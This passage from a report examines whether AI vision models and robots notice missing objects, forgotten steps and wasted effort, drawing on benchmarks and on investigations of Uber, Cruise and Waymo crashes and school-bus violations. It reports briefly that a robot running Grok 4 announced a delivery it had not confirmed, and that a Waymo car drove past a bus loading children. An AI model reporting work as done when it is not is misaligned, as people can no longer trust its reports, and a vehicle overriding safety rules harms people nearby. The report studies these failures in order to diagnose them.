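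The researchers then told the models that an object detector had not found the part. Nine of the ten models improved when they received this report before answering, but none scored above 73%. Guo and colleagues describe the simulated detector as perfect and conclude that the models resist correction. But the models had no information showing that it was perfect, and its reports carried a low confidence score. Some distrust of real detectors is reasonable because they miss parts. OWLv2, which the researchers tested, found only 47% of the parts in the original photographs at a standard setting. If a detector like that finds nothing, the probability that the part is missing should rise only from 0.20 to about 0.28.

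Distrust of a detector cannot explain every error. In one case, a model used an image tool to crop the photograph to the aeroplane's tail. The stabiliser was plainly absent, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off.

Missing household items may be easier to recognise than missing aeroplane engines, because a bathroom without a toothbrush is quite ordinary, while an aeroplane without engines contradicts almost everything a model has learned about aeroplanes. But noticing that there are three forks instead of four requires counting, and *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies counting several targets as a common weakness among the 89 VLMs tested. Some of the benchmark's descriptions match nothing in the picture, so the correct count can be zero.

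### Searches that end too early

In most of these tests, someone else chose the picture, but a robot has to choose where to look and when to stop. Agents often stop too early. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu et al., 2026) introduced NativeEmbodied, a benchmark in which 15 VLMs moved through simulated rooms in up to 30 steps, choosing how far to go and how much to turn. Some tasks were questions about a room's contents, such as how many ladles it contained. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 52% of these correctly. In one example, an agent miscounted the ladles after looking at only part of the room.

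Peng and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time. An accurate description of everything in the current view did not significantly improve its performance, and they conclude that advanced VLMs already see well enough. Breaking the task into steps for the model, or letting it jump to any visible target, improved its performance on questions about the room.

This agrees with the scissors example, where a perfect detector made little difference until the robot had searched the whole room. The descriptions covered only the current view, so they left out anything behind the model. The experiment therefore shows that recognising the objects in front of it was not this model's main problem. But the model may still have perceived too little if perception includes turning round to look, as it must for noticing that something is missing.

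*EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 simulated tasks and found similar errors. The best model, GPT-4o, completed 25% of the tasks, while people completed 97%. Models overlooked small objects such as keys, got stuck in one area, or answered a question before exploring the rest of the building. Both papers describe typical errors without counting them, so the share caused by short searches is unknown. The models tested are also at least a year old.

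### An empty desk

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is a rare test of whether a real robot notices an absence. It connected six models to a small wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a way to send messages. In the "Notice Absence" task, a user asks the robot to bring butter but has left the desk marked on the map. The robot passes if it notices this and either asks where the user is or looks elsewhere.

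Each model tried the task five times, and all 30 attempts failed. The people who steered the robot through the same tools passed every time. A model that could pass 45% of the time would fail five trials in a row about once in twenty, so the result is weak evidence about any single model, though it is strong evidence of a problem for the group as a whole.

Sharrock and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of awareness of implicit social cues, but there are other possible causes. A robot may never have reached the desk (an execution or planning failure), never have looked for a person there (a perception error), or have seen an empty chair and not connected it with the delivery (a relevance error). The human operators had the same tools, so the robot's camera was probably good enough.

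The instructions may have contributed, because they told the robot that people at the office were very busy and that it should ask questions only if necessary. But Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 failed every trial of this task, even though it asked so many questions in another task that it failed three trials there. Reluctance to ask therefore probably doesn't explain that model's failures here.

In a related task, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter, and the models succeeded in 10% of trials. In one failure, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and docked with its charger six seconds later. The robot may have treated arriving at a place on the map as completing the delivery, which would give it no reason to check whether anyone was there. One could test this by adding the sentence "nobody is at the desk" to the input. If the robot then asked where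 the user was, it had only been missing the fact that the user wasn't there.

### Omitted steps

A missing action is harder to identify than a missing object because a forgotten step looks the same as one the person hasn't done yet. The survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) divides mistakes in tasks such as cooking into missing, incorrect and extra steps.

*CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) provided an early dataset of examples. Eight people wore head-mounted cameras while they cooked 24 recipes in ten kitchens, producing 384 recordings. They made some mistakes deliberately, often from a script, and others by accident. One participant set out to make three mistakes in a cucumber dish and also forgot to peel the cucumber. The VLMs of the time could tell whether a cucumber appeared in the video, but they struggled to tell whether the person had chopped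 a *completely peeled* one, which requires connecting moments that are far apart.

*Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) uses the same recordings but excludes missing and wrongly ordered steps from its evaluation to focus on steps that people carry out badly. A good score on such a test is not evidence that a system would notice a forgotten step.

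Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, built a system that checks video of someone cooking against the written recipe. The system analyses a window of video, extending it by five seconds at a time until it detects a completed step. It then labels the step as correct, done differently from the instructions, failed, a correction of an earlier failure, or unnecessary. The better of two versions scored 84% at detecting mistakes on a measure that also requires roughly correct start and end times, but the test included only 25 videos with errors.

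The system handles omissions by subtraction:

omitted steps = steps in the recipe − steps detected in the whole video

It makes this calculation only when the video ends, because a step that seems to be missing earlier may still happen. As a result, it may detect a missed step, such as adding salt, too late for anyone to correct it.

Subtraction also wrongly reports a step as omitted whenever the system fails to detect that the cook did it. Suppose a system detects each step with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. If a cook correctly completes a ten-step recipe, the system will detect all ten steps with a probability of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. About 40% of the time, it will wrongly report at least one omission.

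### Waste depends on the goal

None of the seven error types in *CaptainCook4D* covers wasted effort. The label for unnecessary steps used by Feldman and colleagues comes closer, but it covers actions outside the recipe, such as adding raisins. It would not apply to someone who follows the recipe correctly but takes six trips to the fridge to fetch six eggs.

To recognise waste, an observer has to compare what a person did with the cheapest way of achieving the same goal:

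waste = cost of the actions − lowest cost of reaching the goal

Suppose a woman picks up a glass from a table four metres from the sink. She walks three metres to the window and then five metres from there to the sink. She wasted four metres if she only wanted to put the glass in the sink, but none if she also wanted to check that the window was shut.

People seem to make such comparisons from infancy. In a 1995 experiment by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues, 12-month-olds repeatedly watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Infants who had first seen the jump with no barrier in the way showed no such difference. Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events,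 so the researchers concluded that the infants had expected the circle to take the most efficient route.

The barrier alone determined whether the jump was wasteful. A robot that failed to detect the barrier would misjudge an efficient jump as wasteful. A robot that detected it but misunderstood the goal could make the same mistake.

Observers usually have to infer the goal from the same actions whose efficiency they are judging, which makes the problem partly circular. Suppose a robot starts with a 0.9 probability that the woman wants only to reach the sink and a 0.1 probability that she also wants to check the window. In a simple model of inference, the robot multiplies each goal's probability by e^(−β × waste) and rescales the results, where β measures how efficient it assumes people to be. If β is 1 per metre, the probability that she wanted only the sink falls to 0.14, so the robot concludes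 that she probably wasted nothing. If β is 0.25, that probability falls only to 0.77, and the robot concludes that she probably took a pointless detour.

A robot will therefore explain away nearly all waste if it assumes people are highly efficient, and will see waste in errands it doesn't understand if it assumes they are careless. A detour may also have no hidden purpose. The woman may not know the shorter way, like the walker Alice, who didn't realise that the buildings around the bakery were unlocked.

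Researchers can measure an agent's own wasted effort more easily, for example with path-length scores, because they set its goal. In NativeEmbodied, agents often turned back and forth without learning anything new. One turned left 30 degrees and then right 15 degrees twice, returning to its original view. In EmbodiedEval, 40% of GPT-4o's actions were attempts to interact with something, and only about 10% of those attempts worked. For people, the figures were 19% and 97%.

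Whether a repeated search is wasteful depends on the robot's goal. A second search achieves nothing if the robot has already found the scissors. But if it has to decide whether they are missing, a second search that also fails to find them raises the probability that they are missing from 0.56 to 0.86, provided the errors of the two searches are independent.

### Help that nobody asked for

Some recent agents choose household tasks for themselves. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, which uses a language model to choose goals for a simulated household agent according to seven weighted values. A conventional planning program then works out the actions. One of the values, "stewardship", includes looking after the home. The evaluation gives diminishing credit for similar actions, so an agent gains little by repeatedly cleaning the same clean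 table.

The agent receives a complete symbolic description of its surroundings, with statements such as "the apple is on the table". Planning programs of this kind normally treat anything absent from the description as false, so if no statement places a fork on the table, the program assumes there is none. This assumption is safe in the simulator, but a robot with a camera would be wrong to make it, since the fork may be behind the salad bowl. ValuePlanner thus addresses what an agent should do once it knows something is missing, but not how it would notice, and a robot needs to do both. In NormAct, planners left most running taps on even though the taps were in view.

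The simulated home also contains no other people, so nobody can object to the agent's help. In a real home, the robot has to decide whether to mention what it has noticed. Suppose a correct remark has benefit *b* and a mistaken one has cost *c*. The robot should speak if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

where p is the probability that it is right. If b and c are equal, it should speak when p is above 0.5. It would say nothing about the scissors after the partial search (0.32) and mention them after the complete one (0.56). If a false alarm does twice as much harm as a correct remark does good, p has to be above 0.67, and the robot should stay silent in both cases.

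*Speak When You See It* (2026) similarly argues that assistants should wait for evidence before speaking, instead of speaking at set times. However, a warning that the cook has forgotten the salt becomes less useful as the meal gets closer, even though the robot becomes surer that the warning is correct.

A correct remark can also be unwelcome, which makes *b* negative. The host may have set out three forks because a guest has just cancelled. Someone carrying plates one at a time may be recovering from an operation, or may enjoy having a reason to leave the table. Most people would rather be told about a missing ingredient than about their inefficient way of washing up, particularly in front of guests. The robot could sometimes avoid this by quietly bringing a fork, but it would then need to know whether it may open the drawer.

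The tests of missing objects and steps score whether a system noticed correctly, but not whether anyone wanted to be told. A robot that doesn't mention a missing fork may have overlooked it, or may have noticed and kept quiet out of tact. To tell which, an evaluator could privately ask the robot whether anything is missing, but the question itself might prompt it to check for the first time. A record of what the robot had detected beforehand would be better evidence.

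## Accidents and field studies of robots among people

After a serious accident, investigators can sometimes obtain a record of what the robot detected and when. The most detailed public accounts concern self-driving cars, which must follow norms about pedestrians, school buses and what to do after a collision.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber operator was supervising from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and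 Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
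| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked it until impact. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the object was crossing the road. The system assumed that an "other" object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

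Near a crosswalk, the software also assigned pedestrians a goal, which it used to predict their path. Elsewhere it assigned no goal and could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system never classified this woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The designers had in effect predicted that people would follow the norm of crossing at crosswalks.

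The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a different rule then delayed its response by one second. Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms, so the software used that second to check the hazard or wait for the operator to take over, without warning her. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision within set limits, one of which was a deceleration of 7 m/s². Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

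A rough calculation shows how much each failure mattered. A car travelling at speed v needs a deceleration of

a = v² / 2d

to stop within distance d. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it. By 1.2 seconds, the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres away, and it needed 8.4 m/s², more than the software allowed. However, police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If the software had used all of this at once, the car would have stopped just short of her or, allowing for the time brakes take to act, hit her much more slowly.

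The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also judged that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Volvo's emergency braking might also have prevented the crash or reduced its severity, but Uber's system switched it off. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

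In this report's terms, the first failure was a perception error, because the system measured an object's position but did not recognize that a person was crossing. The braking rule reflected a choice about priorities. It reduced false alarms but allowed a worse crash, and it relied on the operator to compensate. Correcting either might have saved her life, so the blame cannot be clearly divided between perception and values.

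### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before hitting her.

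After the impact, the car lost track of the woman because most of her body was out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A wheel ran over her before the car came to a halt. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car could then have made an emergency stop where it was. Instead, it classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and causing severe injuries.

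Pulling over after a minor collision is usually both considerate and cautious, since it gets a damaged car out of traffic. But it is cautious only if nobody is under the car or in its way, so the car has to perceive whether anyone is there. The designers had given the car a reasonable rule for side impacts, but it applied that rule to a different kind of impact.

Suppose, for illustration, that dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%. If the rest of the software treats a label such as "side collision" as certain, it in effect sets that probability to zero. In that case, even giving a person's life enormous weight would not have prevented the dragging.

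The car had some evidence of where the woman was. According to Electrek, Exponent found that her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a wide-angle side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It had also been tracking a person just ahead who disappeared at the moment of a collision. Like the missing fork, her absence was informative only to a system that treated her as still being somewhere.

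A rule that depended less on perception would have kept the car still after any impact until someone had checked around and beneath it. According to IoT World Today, the investigators said that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance, and even this rule requires the car to detect that it has hit something.

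### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless cars have broken this rule repeatedly, and public documents suggest more than one cause.

The first federal investigation concerned an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its whole left side. The stop arm was on the left, so the car may not have been able to see it from where it first stopped, but that wouldn't explain why it carried on after turning in front of the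 bus.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In some cases, while a car was yielding to a stopped school bus, the software determined that the car might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

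This feature predated the trouble, which began with software that Waymo released in August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September. The software changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars started classifying themselves as in the way of a priority vehicle during these encounters only after that change.

The recall therefore describes two faults. The first was probably a perception error, produced by the new prediction method. The software treated the car as obstructing the bus, but a bus that is loading children has no need to move. The second was a value error, because the car should have stayed put even if it had been obstructing the bus. This error was already in the software but did no known harm until the predictions changed. Similarly, the robot that gave too little weight to interruptions behaved perfectly while it could detect conversations.

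Waymo issued an update intended to keep its cars from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company finished installing it on 17 November 2025 and reported 12 citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

This explanation may not cover every incident. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, and the August release cannot have caused any that took place before it. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a Waymo statement that also mentions collecting data on buses' light patterns with the Austin school district, which suggests that the company was working on detection as well.

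An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had yet another cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

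The car requested the fact on which the norm depends, as in the experiments that supply missing information, but the information it received was false. It had stopped, and it moved once it was told that the norm did not apply. The obvious fault was therefore the worker's misperception or carelessness, and the car's norms may have been sound.

But the car also had its own view of the bus. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told a US senator its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff. Whether the car should have rejected this one depends on how strong its own evidence was. If its cameras showed the lights clearly, the designers gave the worker's answer too much weight. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March, does not describe what the software detected or give a probable cause.

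NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo cars on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The investigation replaced an earlier inquiry and was still at an early stage in December 2026. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

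The later incidents may have happened because the update did not fully correct the priorities, because the cars failed to recognise some buses' signals, or because remote staff again gave wrong answers. The published documents show that remote staff gave a wrong answer in one incident, but do not explain the other incidents.

Another recall suggests that Waymo's cars have had trouble staying stopped in other situations. In late November 2026, the company issued two recalls that appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

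### Robots on pavements, in hospitals and in warehouses

Slower robots rarely cause such serious injuries, and they may do the most harm when they stand still. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road when she found a Starship delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. She had to get past it to leave the road before the traffic started. The university suspended the robots' trial after she described the incident publicly.

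Stopping put someone else in danger here, whereas in the freezing robot problem it mainly keeps the robot from getting anywhere. To stop safely, the robot needed to recognise the ramp, notice that a wheelchair user was approaching and connect the two. We can't tell from her account which of these it failed to do, or whether it had any rule about keeping ramps clear. A robot that never stopped on ramps would still need to detect ramps, but not wheelchairs.

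In a 2008 paper, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi described how staff on different wards of a hospital reacted to a robot that delivered supplies. Maternity staff generally accepted the robot and fitted it into their work, while staff on some medical wards, who had heavier workloads and less tolerance for interruptions, resented it. The wards also differed in how crowded their corridors were.

The same behaviour was therefore acceptable in one part of the building and annoying in another. A robot that measured every distance correctly would still need to detect how busy the people around it were. A hospital could supply some of this information by specifying which wards the robot should treat as busy, but a quiet ward can have an emergency. The study used observation and interviews, so it shows what people objected to during real work, which laboratory experiments with idle participants can't.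 It does not separate the effects of workload and crowded corridors.

A two-legged humanoid has to keep balancing, so if it cuts its power when someone approaches, as an industrial arm might, it may fall on them. As of September 2026, Agility Robotics' humanoid instead crouches when a person comes near, which reduces how far it could fall.

This response depends on perception, as Cruise's pullover did, and it takes time. If lowering took two seconds, an invented figure, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to detect them at least that far away. A protective separation distance would have to include those 3.2 metres. If the robot failed to detect someone, it would stay at full height and keep working. False alarms do much less harm here than in Uber's case, since a robot that crouches for a trolley only loses some time, so its designers can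 use a more sensitive detector.

### What accident reports cannot measure

People investigate these events because something went wrong, so we can learn little from a fatal failure to predict a pedestrian's path about how often the same software misclassified people without hitting them. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The company's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about a year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car.

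Counts of violations are also hard to turn into rates. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations occurred over roughly seven weeks, or about one for every 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles did not involve a stopped school bus. A rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, compared with the same rate for human drivers, would be more useful. Citations also omit any violation that no officer or camera recorded. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district said it had video of 20 passes since August 2025, while the recall attributes only 12 citations to the software fault across all cities.

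Companies also hold most of the evidence. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Investigators checked the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recording modules, and the records matched. But the investigators had no second source for the system's classifications of objects, which matter most for determining what it perceived.

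The Cruise investigation was less open. Cruise paid for both published inquiries, a technical one by Exponent and another by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Exponent report is redacted (Koopman, 2024). Quinn Emanuel also had General Motors as a client and wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024). Even with access to Cruise's staff and records, the law firm could not establish what the remote assistance team had seen that evening (Fortune, 2024).

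Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash that included the dragging, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and Cruise's staff did not mention it. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose that the car moved forward after the first impact.

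In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo stated that its technology detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If so, the car could not have seen her sooner, but it remains open whether it should have been driving more slowly past a place where a child might be hidden. Waymo's account may be accurate, but without the sensor data, outsiders can't check whether the car detected her late or responded late.

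Nobody can repeat an accident with better perception and everything else unchanged. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash came closest, but they used ideal sensors and so left out the errors a real system would have made.

### Records that would help assign the cause

Investigators could distinguish the errors much more often if robots recorded each stage between sensing and movement.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
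|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the robot could have detected the fact, such as the bus's flashing lights in Atlanta |
| Detections and their confidence, including those the software dropped | Whether it detected the fact and then lost it, as with the legs in San Francisco |
| Predictions about other people and vehicles | Whether it misjudged what someone was about to do, as in Tempe |
| Plans it considered, and the rule or score that decided between them | Whether it ignored a fact or gave it too little weight |
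| Commands and measured movements | Whether it carried out the plan |
| Messages to and from remote staff, with the images on their screens | Whether a person supplied a false fact, and why |
| Software version and recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, as with Waymo's August release |

The fourth record is the most important for telling relevance errors from value errors. Suppose a car correctly detects a school bus's flashing lights but drives past the bus. If its log contains no plan to stay put, the car may never have connected the lights with its route. If the log shows that the car ranked such a plan below moving out of the way, its priorities were at fault.

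Investigators could then replay the recorded data through the same version of the software, correcting one fact at a time. For the Tempe crash, they would label the woman a pedestrian from the first detection. For San Francisco, they would add a person underneath the car. As in the experiments with cues, a better plan would suggest that the software had lacked the fact it needed, while an unchanged plan would suggest a problem with its rules. The replay is useful only until the new plan would have changed events, because the recording can't show how people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

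A replay would matter even more for a driving system that learns to turn images directly into movements, because its log may contain no classifications or named rules. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* illustrates that a record of what such a model represented would not by itself show what affected its movements.

Someone other than the company should hold a copy of the data, and evidence from outside the robot is also useful. In Austin, the school bus had its own cameras, which record vehicles that fail to stop.

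Robots also have to decide when to save this data. The Volvo's standard modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, which is enough to study a crash but too little to show what the operator did in the previous half hour. Many broken norms involve no impact. A delivery robot that blocked someone on a kerb ramp would register a routine wait, and its owner would probably have no reason to keep the data unless that person complained in time.
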